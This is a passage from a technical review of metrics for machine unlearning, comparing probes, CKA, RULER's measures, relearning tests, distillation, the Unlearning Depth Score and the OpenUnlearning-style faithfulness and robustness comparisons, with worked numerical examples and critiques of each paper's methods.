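Probe scores from different papers are not comparable. Yong and colleagues also removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, but their probe recognised only 45% of it in a retain-only model. They trained both the networks and the probe differently. A probe score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester has probed a retain-only model in the same way. (Activation patching, the technique behind the Unlearning Depth Score, copies internal activations between models and needs no trained probe.)

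### Comparing representations with retrained models

A more direct check is to compare the unlearned model's representations with those of a retain-only model. Comparing them number by number doesn't work for networks trained independently, because a feature at position 7 in one network's representation may be at position 300 in the other's, or spread over many positions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead calculates how similar each pair of images is within each network, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. It ranges from 0, when the patterns of similarity are unrelated, to 1, when they are the same.

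Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, applied CKA to classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million images. They removed 100 to 300 of its 1,000 classes, while most earlier studies had removed between one and ten classes from much smaller datasets. When they removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50, the unlearned models appeared close to a retrained one in accuracy. Measured with CKA, however, every unlearned model was still closer to the original, and the methods ranked in a different order.

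Some of that closeness is harmless. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so it keeps the original's chance features along with its knowledge, while a retrained model develops different ones. Even a perfect unlearning method might therefore leave a model closer to the original than a retrained model would be. As with FADE, the useful baseline is the distance between retrained models.

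Yong and colleagues measured this with ten ResNet-18 models retrained without CIFAR-10's airplane class. Training them took just under one GPU-hour. On airplane images, the CKA between pairs of these models averaged 0.80 and mostly lay between 0.78 and 0.84. The original model's CKA with them was 0.58. Three unlearned models that labelled no airplane correctly had CKAs of 0.60 (SSD), 0.52 (SCRUB) and 0.09 (a method called Amnesiac). By this measure, SCRUB and Amnesiac left the model further from the retrained ones than it was before unlearning. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their unlearned models using FADE.

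They also checked whether unlearning shifts a model's representations in the same direction as retraining. For each model, they averaged the representations of a set of images and subtracted the original model's average. They then took the cosine between the unlearned model's shift and the retrained model's shift, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

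| Model | Direction on airplane images | Direction on retained images |
|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| SCRUB | 0.93 | −0.28 |
| SSD | 0.88 | −0.34 |
| Amnesiac | 0.77 | 0.28 |

Yong and colleagues conclude that for images in the forget set, unlearning partly follows retraining, but for images in the retain set, it departs from it. However, the retain-set comparison is less fair than it looks. Suppose the original and two retrained models differ on retained images only through chance variations of equal size. The retrained models' shifts from the original would still have a cosine of about 0.5, because both are measured from the same model. If unlearning made a small unrelated change, its shift would have a cosine of about 0 with either of them. The observed cosine of 0.54 between retraining shifts may therefore reflect chance variation that an unlearning method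 need not reproduce.

Chance is a less plausible explanation for SCRUB's negative score, because SCRUB moved the average representation of retained images 4.6 times as far as retraining did. An ordinary utility score would not have shown this shift, since accuracy on those images was 99%.

Finally, Yong and colleagues resampled the ten retrained models 10,000 times to see how often each unlearned model fell outside their range on six measures based on CKA and direction. Six of the seven unlearning methods fell outside the range on all six measures, and the seventh did so on four. An eleventh retrained model stayed inside on five measures and was borderline on the sixth. Yong and colleagues treat a result outside the range as evidence of a mismatch, but they don't treat a result inside it as proof of forgetting. Remaining memory can cause a mismatch, but so can inherited chance features or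 general damage.

### RULER's three measures

CKA gives one number for a whole set of images, but a deletion request may concern a single person. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) proposes measures that start from individual records. They calculate the cosine similarity between one model's last representation of a record and another's. The original and retrained models must start from the same random weights so that positions in the two representations correspond.

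- M1 is the average similarity of the forget records between the unlearned and retrained models.
- M2 is M1 minus the median of the same similarity for retained records. A negative value is supposed to mean that the model still holds traces of the forget records.
- M3 is M1 minus the average similarity of the forget records between the original and retrained models. A positive value means that unlearning has moved the forget records towards their places in the retrained model.

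Suppose a forget set has three records and the tester samples five retained ones, with these invented similarities to the retrained model.

| Records and model | Similarities | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget records, original model | 0.90, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Forget records, unlearned model | 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Retained records, unlearned model | 0.90, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

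M1 is 0.95, M2 is 0.95 − 0.97 = −0.02, and M3 is 0.95 − 0.93 = +0.02. Unlearning has made the forget records match the retrained model more closely, but still less closely than retained records do.

Cosma and Finke tested small networks on ten tabular datasets, such as income and medical records, with ten training seeds each. They removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the records with four methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, further training on the retain set, and SCRUB. On average, all four passed the usual tests of accuracy and membership inference. M2 was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in ten. M3 was also negative overall, so unlearning had moved the forget records away from their places in the retrained model.

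The M2 gaps were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047, and many of them may have come from how M2 is defined. M2 subtracts a median from an average, and a few unusually low similarities pull the average below the median even if the two groups are the same. If the forget records in the example had the same five similarities as the retained ones, M1 would be 0.96 and M2 would still be −0.01.

Cosma and Finke report this weakness themselves. When they subtracted the retained records' average instead of their median, M2 changed sign in five of the 12 combinations. In a simpler test, all 12 were significant with the median but only three with the average. In defence of the median, they show that M2 is centred near zero for pairs of independently retrained models. But the models in those pairs start from different random weights, so their similarities may have a different spread from those in the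 main experiment, and the check doesn't show whether the small gaps there are real.

M2 also depends on how the networks are trained. The main experiments used the whole training set for every update. When the networks were updated on small batches instead, as is normal for large models, M2 became positive for three of the four methods. Cosma and Finke conclude that M2 is suitable for audits but not for very large models. They also found no exploitable risk from the traces in their tabular classifiers when outsiders see only the outputs.

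A fourth measure, M4, can be computed without a retrained model, but a tester still needs one before taking a high value as a sign of memory. M4 checks whether forget records lie unusually close to retained ones within the unlearned model, and 0.5 is supposed to mean that they don't. On the tabular data, retrained models had M4 values similar to those of the unlearned models, so deviations from 0.5 there reflected the dataset.

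### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model on some of the material it was meant to forget and records how quickly its performance returns. A model that never saw the material can also improve with this training, so the tester gives a retain-only model the same training for comparison. If the unlearned model learns much faster, it probably retained some knowledge of the material.

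Yong and colleagues trained their classifiers on five airplane images and counted the epochs until a model recognised 90% of the airplanes in the test set. The table combines the results with their probe and CKA scores. The last column gives accuracy on the other classes when the model reached 90% on airplanes. POUR-D is a method that changes representations directly.

| Model | Probe accuracy on airplanes | CKA on airplanes | Models that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes |
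|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 45% | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 70% | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70% | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 46% | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 75% | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Seven of the ten retain-only models "recovered" airplanes, so without the control a tester could have wrongly concluded that they had hidden knowledge of the class. The evidence that the SSD models kept such knowledge is fairly strong. All three relearned faster than any retain-only model, which would happen by chance once in 286 times if the label "unlearned" were arbitrary. They also lost much less of their accuracy on other classes.

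SCRUB's models relearned fastest, but they misclassified every image from the other classes. They had probably begun labeling every image an airplane, which is easy to learn from five airplane images and requires no memory of the class. A tester could prevent this by mixing retained images into the training.

Amnesiac's results conflict. The probe separates airplanes far better with Amnesiac's models than with the retain-only ones, yet none of Amnesiac's models relearned the class in the time allowed. Slow relearning may mean only that unlearning made the network harder to train. If the retain-only models are the standard, relearning more slowly than they do is also a mismatch.

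Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, treat slow relearning as a goal. Their score adds up, over K steps of relearning, how far the model's error on the forget set is above the lowest error it can reach:

delay = Σ (error after step t − lowest error), for t = 0 to K

The delay includes the error before relearning begins, so a method can raise its score just by making the forgotten answers extremely unlikely, even though a higher score is supposed to mean better unlearning. Suppose the lowest error is 0.1. A retain-only model has errors of 3.1, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.6, which gives a delay of 3.0 + 2.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 9. A model damaged by gradient ascent has errors of 9.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 9 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 10. The damaged model scores higher, although it fully relearned the answers after two steps and the retain-only model is still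 learning. Plotting the separate error curves beside those of several retain-only models would show this.

### Copying a retain-only model's outputs

The methods in the tests so far didn't match a retain-only model's outputs very closely, and a closer match might remove the hidden traces they left. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training an original model directly on a retain-only model's outputs. The experiment was meant to test the principle and isn't a practical way to unlearn.

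The experiment had two settings. In the first, the original language model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the retain-only model was trained only on the English. In the second, the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The retain-only model in this setting was trained for as many steps as the original, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

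In each setting, the procedure had three steps.

1. They trained the original model to give the same probabilities as the retain-only model on both the forget and retain sets, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero.
2. They did the same with a new network that started from random weights.
3. They trained both copies and the retain-only model on forget-set data for 500 steps. They repeated this at several learning rates and compared the fastest recovery at each point.

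The copy that started from the original model relearned Korean, multiplication and division significantly faster than the retain-only model. The copy that started from random weights relearned them at nearly the same speed as the retain-only model. Both copies had gone through the same training and gave almost the same outputs, so the difference in speed most likely comes from what remained in the original's weights.

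This is the best evidence that equivalent outputs are not enough, and it counts against Cho and colleagues' hope that methods with a low FADE would resist relearning. The first step reduces a quantity closely related to FADE almost to zero on the texts in question, so such a copy could pass their test and still relearn quickly.

The experiment has limits. The divergence was close to zero but not exactly zero, and the two models might still differ on other texts. The models were small and the forgotten material was a whole language or skill, whereas a few records in a large model might leave much weaker traces. In the language setting, the original had trained on twice as much text as the retain-only model, which could have made it a better learner in general. The arithmetic setting removes that explanation, because the two models trained for the same number of steps, and the result was the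 same.

Copying an unlearned model into a network with random starting weights may remove more of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to the original model and then trained such a network to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The new networks relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than the unlearned models, in some cases almost as slowly as a retain-only model. The benefit was smaller for RMU in the arithmetic setting, where unlearning had left accuracy at 6.8% on the forgotten problems and only 62% on the retained ones.

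Training a new network takes a lot of compute, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with noise and repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × noise

The network does not change when α is 0, and it starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. At its strongest setting, this method was as hard to reverse as retraining without the unwanted data and used 60% to 80% as much compute.

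### Whether further training reveals knowledge or adds it

A serious objection to relearning tests is that training on forgotten material may put the knowledge into the model instead of revealing what was already there. Gao and colleagues raise a related concern. They consider relearning time an unsuitable metric because performance on forgotten data is easy to restore. The first objection also applies to their probes, which are trained on labelled examples of the forgotten class.

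Comparison with a retain-only control mostly accounts for what the training itself teaches, because both models receive the same training and only the difference in learning speed counts as evidence. But the control can't show what caused that difference. In the language setting, the unlearned model may have kept general skills, such as handling Korean characters, without keeping any particular document. Keeping those skills is a failure if the aim was to remove the ability to use Korean, but it would reveal nothing about a person whose letter was in the training data. For a privacy request, the right control would be a model trained on other Korean documents but not on that letter.

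A tester can also keep the relearning material separate from the test questions. With TOFU, the tester could train on half of the questions about an author and test on the other half. For example, an invented author's birthplace and genre can't be used to work out the father's profession. If, after training on those facts, the unlearned model gives the right profession more often than a retain-only model given the same training, the knowledge must have still been in the unlearned model before relearning.

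The risk from fast recovery depends on what the attacker has to supply. Someone who needs a patient's full record to make a model relearn it gains little, because they already have the record. The risk is greater if a small part of the data brings back the rest, as when five airplane images restored a classifier's ability to recognise other airplanes.

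## Testing the metrics on models whose training is known

Output scores, probes and relearning tests often give conflicting results for the same model, so the metrics need checking. One way is to apply a metric to models whose training data the tester chose, and see whether the scores match what those models learned. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) did this with 12 metrics, and two later papers adapted the test. The three papers reach sharply different conclusions about the truth ratio, on which TOFU's forget quality is based.

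### Two pools of models

Dorna and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on different versions of TOFU to make 60 models. The 30 models in the positive pool learned the facts in the 10% forget set, and the 30 in the negative pool did not. All 60 also trained on the retain set.

| | Positive pool, added to the retain set | Negative pool, added to the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models | The forget set as it stands | Nothing |
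| Ten models | The forget set with paraphrased answers | Forget-set questions with wrong answers |
| Ten models | Biographies containing the forget-set facts | Biographies of celebrities |

Each group of ten has two copies for each of five learning rates, one saved after five epochs and the other after ten. Both pools contain models trained on short answers and models trained on biographies, so a metric that only detects writing style should do badly.

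Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it gives higher knowledge scores to the positive pool than to the negative pool. They measure this with the AUC, which PrivLeak also uses. Here it is the share of positive-negative pairs of models in which the positive model scores higher, with ties counting as half, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three positive models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two positive models score higher than all three negative ones and the third scores higher than two of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

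For each metric, they also find the threshold that sorts the most models into the right pool. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 sorts five of the six models correctly.

### Quantisation and relearning

None of the 60 models has been through unlearning, which may hide a fact in ways that ordinary training does not. Testing a metric on unlearned models is harder, because nobody knows how much they retain. Dorna and colleagues therefore test indirectly, by changing models that score as unlearned on a metric and checking whether the score moves more than it should.

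One change is quantisation, which stores each of the model's weights with less precision, here in 4 bits. This adds no information, so if the knowledge score jumps, the metric probably missed something that was already there. The other is relearning, one epoch of training on the forget set, which they also give to retain-only models. If m is a score that rises with knowledge, the two measures of robustness are

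Q = min(m before quantisation / m after quantisation, 1)

R = min(rise in m for the retain-only model / rise in m for the unlearned model, 1)

The paper prints the fraction in Q upside down, which would reward the increase that Q is meant to penalise. With the fraction corrected, Q is 0.8 if quantisation raises a model's ROUGE from 0.20 to 0.25. If relearning raises ROUGE by 0.15 in the retain-only model and by 0.30 in the unlearned one, R is 0.5.

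They started with about 400 models unlearned by eight methods and dropped any that had lost more than 20% of their utility. Robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. The table shows eight of the 12 metrics.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
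| Exact memorisation | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the original answer | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Min-K% membership attack | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Min-K%++ membership attack | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength, which performed best, measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest correctly. If a model needs the first three tokens of a 12-token answer, the score is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks as most likely when given all the correct tokens before each one.

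The truth ratio has the highest faithfulness of all 12 metrics. Dorna and colleagues use a version that rises with the model's knowledge, P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong)), which equals 1/(1 + R), where R is TOFU's truth ratio. A TOFU ratio of 0.56 becomes 0.64, and 0.90 becomes 0.53. The paraphrase's probability alone has a faithfulness of only 0.71, so comparing it with the probability of wrong answers seems to help, as Maini and colleagues intended.

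The relearning column is harder to interpret. Unlearned models can relearn quickly for reasons other than hidden facts, and a metric that accurately records this relearning still gets a low R. The models used in the robustness tests also depend on the metric, because a model that counts as unlearned by one metric may not by another. Two metrics' values of R can therefore describe different sets of models.

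A metric that detects knowledge well can still produce a poor ranking of unlearning methods. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by utility and by how little knowledge remained, gradient difference came first. It scored 0.97 on forgetting, far above the retain-only model's 0.31, so it had overshot. When they added a score for matching the retain-only model under membership attacks, gradient difference fell to last and SimNPO came first.

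### The Unlearning Depth Score

These 12 metrics all use a model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which uses the model's internal representations. Activation patching replaces one model's representation at a chosen layer with another model's representation of the same text, then runs the remaining layers.

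Computing the score requires the original, retain-only and unlearned models. For each question, the tester supplies the correct answer and looks only at the part that states the fact, such as "Historical Fiction".

1. In the first stage, the tester patches the retain-only model's representation into the original model, one layer at a time. The fall in the fact's average log-probability per token is Δ₁. A large fall means that the original model holds something at that layer which the retain-only model lacks. The tester keeps the layers where Δ₁ is above 0.05.
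2. In the second stage, the tester repeats this with the unlearned model's representation and calls the fall Δ₂. If the fact has gone from a layer, Δ₂ should be about as large as Δ₁. If the fact is intact, Δ₂ should be about zero.
3. The layer ratio is Δ₂/Δ₁, with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1.
4. The question's score is the average of the layer ratios, weighted by Δ₁:

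UDS = Σ (Δ₁ × layer ratio) / Σ Δ₁

A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retain-only model. The model's UDS is the average over all questions. The original model's later layers may restore part of a missing fact from the rest of the text, but this is equally possible in both stages.

Lee and colleagues give an example from a model trained with DPO to refuse. The fact is "historical fiction", and the table shows five of the layers.

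| Layer | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Layer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The values of Δ₁ add up to 4.249 and the weighted ratios to 0.862, so these layers give a score of 0.20. The full calculation gives 0.209, meaning that most of the fact is still recoverable. A simpler method, the logit lens, converts each layer's representation directly into word probabilities. It gives the same example a score of 0.801, which is close to complete erasure. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning may have changed the form of the representation, so that direct conversion fails but the original model's later layers can still use it.

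One check is to score models that never saw part of the forget set. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained without 10% of the facts scored 0.153, and one trained without half of them scored 0.496. The corresponding 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.101 and 0.455. The score therefore roughly tracks the share of missing facts.

Because it is an average, it can also hide facts that the model has kept. The threshold that best separates the positive and negative pools is 0.77, so a model that fully erased 80% of the facts and kept the rest intact would count as erased. Scores for individual questions would show this, and they can vary a lot. In a model trained to answer "I don't know", yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624, while questions about names, book titles and other facts averaged below 0.05.

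UDS measures how much a model has erased, not how closely it resembles the retain-only model. Because the layer ratio can't exceed 1, a model with wrecked representations could get a perfect score. The best UNDIAL model had a UDS of 0.871 but scored only 0.091 on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely it matched the retain-only model under membership attacks.

The second stage can also run without a retain-only model. Averaging Δ₂ over all layers and questions ranked 150 unlearned models in nearly the same order as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994). This average would help a developer choose between unlearning methods, but it doesn't provide a threshold for when to stop unlearning. An outside auditor without access to the weights can't use either version.

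### The comparison of 20 metrics

Lee and colleagues tested UDS alongside the 12 earlier metrics. They added four membership scores measured relative to a retain-only model and three other measures of internal differences: CKA, the logit lens and a measure of how sensitive the model is to changes in its weights. They used 30 models in each pool and 150 models unlearned with eight methods, all based on the same 1-billion-parameter Llama and TOFU's 10% forget set.

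They also replaced both robustness formulas:

Q = 1 − |m after − m before| / (m after + m before)

R = 1 − |rise in unlearned − rise in retain-only| / (|rise in unlearned| + |rise in retain-only|)

The old formulas penalise a metric only when knowledge seems to return. But quantisation can also lower a model's ROUGE by garbling its text, regardless of what the model knows. If ROUGE falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the old Q is 1, the top score, and the new Q is 0.8. If relearning raises a score by 0.15 in the retain-only model and by 0.05 in the unlearned one, the old R is 1 and the new R is 0.5.

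| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Logit lens | 0.902 | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Extraction strength | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Min-K%, relative to retain-only | 0.786 | 0.891 | 0.710 | 0.697 |
| Min-K%++, relative to retain-only | 0.686 | 0.799 | 0.643 | 0.566 |
| Truth ratio | 0.542 | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
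| ROUGE | 0.456 | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| CKA | 0.051 | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

UDS ranks first overall and in faithfulness, but its faithfulness lead over the truth ratio is small. It ordered about 874 of the 900 pairs correctly, against about 852 for the truth ratio. The pools are less varied than 30 models each would suggest, because each training run contributed two copies. The score for exact memorisation also fell from 0.90 in the earlier comparison to 0.817 here, a bigger change than the 0.024 gap between UDS and the truth ratio.

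The overall ranking depends heavily on relearning. If robustness were measured by quantisation alone, the truth ratio would score 0.971 and UDS 0.969. With relearning included, the truth ratio falls to 16th place out of 20. Its relearning score was already low in the first comparison, at 0.43, and is now 0.234. Both the formula and the unlearned models changed in between, so the drop has no single clear cause.

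The four membership scores that use a retain-only model range from 0.686 to 0.790 overall, so adding a reference model doesn't make a weak metric strong. Extraction strength does better without one. CKA's total is very low mainly because relearning changes the general pattern of representations after a single epoch. CKA may still be useful for showing that two models differ, but here it was poor at detecting whether a language model contained knowledge of particular facts.

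Lee and colleagues changed the robustness formulas in a comparison where their own metric, UDS, ranked first. Their reason is sound, and the faithfulness result doesn't depend on the formulas, but robustness scores under both versions would show how much the change helped UDS. Dorna and colleagues also had an interest in their comparison, since they include Maini, who led the work on TOFU, but the metric that ranked first there was not from TOFU. Lee and colleagues tested UDS on larger models only with the check on missing facts, and they name other benchmarks and longer answers as open questions.

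### The case against TOFU's score

Both comparisons show that the truth ratio can distinguish models that learned TOFU's facts from models that didn't. This counts against any general claim that a metric with fixed answers can't detect knowledge, but it doesn't contradict Cho and colleagues, whose evidence came from unlearned models. Ordinary finetuning presumably makes both the trained sentence and its paraphrase more likely, so either can reveal the fact. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent suppressed mainly the paraphrases, so a truth ratio that relies on them could score 0.95 on the pools and still miss what the unlearned model remembered.

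The choice of answer may therefore be the problem. The low relearning scores fit this explanation but don't prove it, because neither team repeated the relearning test with the original answers in the truth ratio.

Neither comparison includes forget quality, the p-value computed from the KS gap, although Dorna and colleagues define it and their software can compute it. Converting the gap into a p-value can't affect faithfulness, because with a fixed number of questions a larger gap always gives a smaller p-value, so the models stay in the same order. The conversion does affect whether a model passes at 0.05, but the pool test doesn't evaluate that threshold.

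FADE is also missing from both comparisons, and these pools would not test it fairly. Ten of the 30 negative models were trained on wrong answers to the forget-set questions. They lack the facts, but they probably give those wrong answers with high confidence, which a retain-only model would not do. If FADE placed these ten further from the retain-only model than every positive model and ordered all the other pairs correctly, its faithfulness would be only 20/30, or 0.67, even though its ranking would be correct by the standard of distributional equivalence. A fair test would use retain-only models with different seeds as the negative pool and include refusing and damaged models in the positive pool.

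### A later comparison with image-and-text models

*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to models that answer questions about images. It compared 13 metrics using LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU, a benchmark of personal profiles. The 13 again exclude FADE and UDS, but they include the KS gap from which forget quality is calculated.

| Metric | Faithfulness: Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Relearning: Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
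|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS gap | – | – | 0.991 | – | – | 0.727 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 | 0.43 | 0.234 | 0.992 |
| Probability of an answer | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.70 | 0.642 | 0.789 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.722 | 0.870 | 0.48 | 0.203 | 0.964 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.907 | 0.816 | 0.57 | 0.532 | 0.555 |

The KS gap has the highest faithfulness of the 13 metrics, well above that of the truth ratio without a reference model. A p-value calculated from the same number of questions would rank the models in the same order, so this is the closest thing to a direct test of forget quality, and the result is favourable. The negative pool again included models trained on wrong answers, but they evidently did little to lower the KS gap's faithfulness. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the correct one, has the highest overall score, 0.950.

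The truth ratio's relearning score is almost perfect here, although it was low in both comparisons on TOFU. The symmetric formula can't fully explain this, because Chen and colleagues use the same one-sided R as Dorna and colleagues, who reported 0.43. The score may be high because there was little to forget or relearn. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods, the original model correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks in forget-set statements, and the retain-only model 12.5%. Their ROUGE scores were 0.242 and 0.207. The probability of the correct answer differed more, at 0.499 and 0.254.

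The KS gap didn't separate those two models either. It was 0.14 for the original model and 0.15 for the retain-only one, which was presumably compared with a different retain-only run. All the reported gaps are multiples of 0.01, which suggests that each was computed on 100 questions. In that case, a gap of 0.14 gives a p-value of about 0.28, so the original model would have passed TOFU's test before any unlearning. The faithfulness of 0.991 on the pools evidently didn't hold for the models in the main experiment, perhaps because the pool models had learned the facts more thoroughly.

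Quantisation scores are not comparable across the three papers. Chen and colleagues compute Q from a score that rises with forgetting, whereas the other two teams use one that rises with knowledge. If quantisation raises a model's knowledge score from 0.10 to 0.20, Q is 0.50 with Dorna and colleagues' intended formula and 0.67 with Lee and colleagues'. With Chen and colleagues' formula, the forgetting score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and Q is 0.89. Values near 1 for a metric in the newest comparison may therefore result as much from the formula as from the metric.
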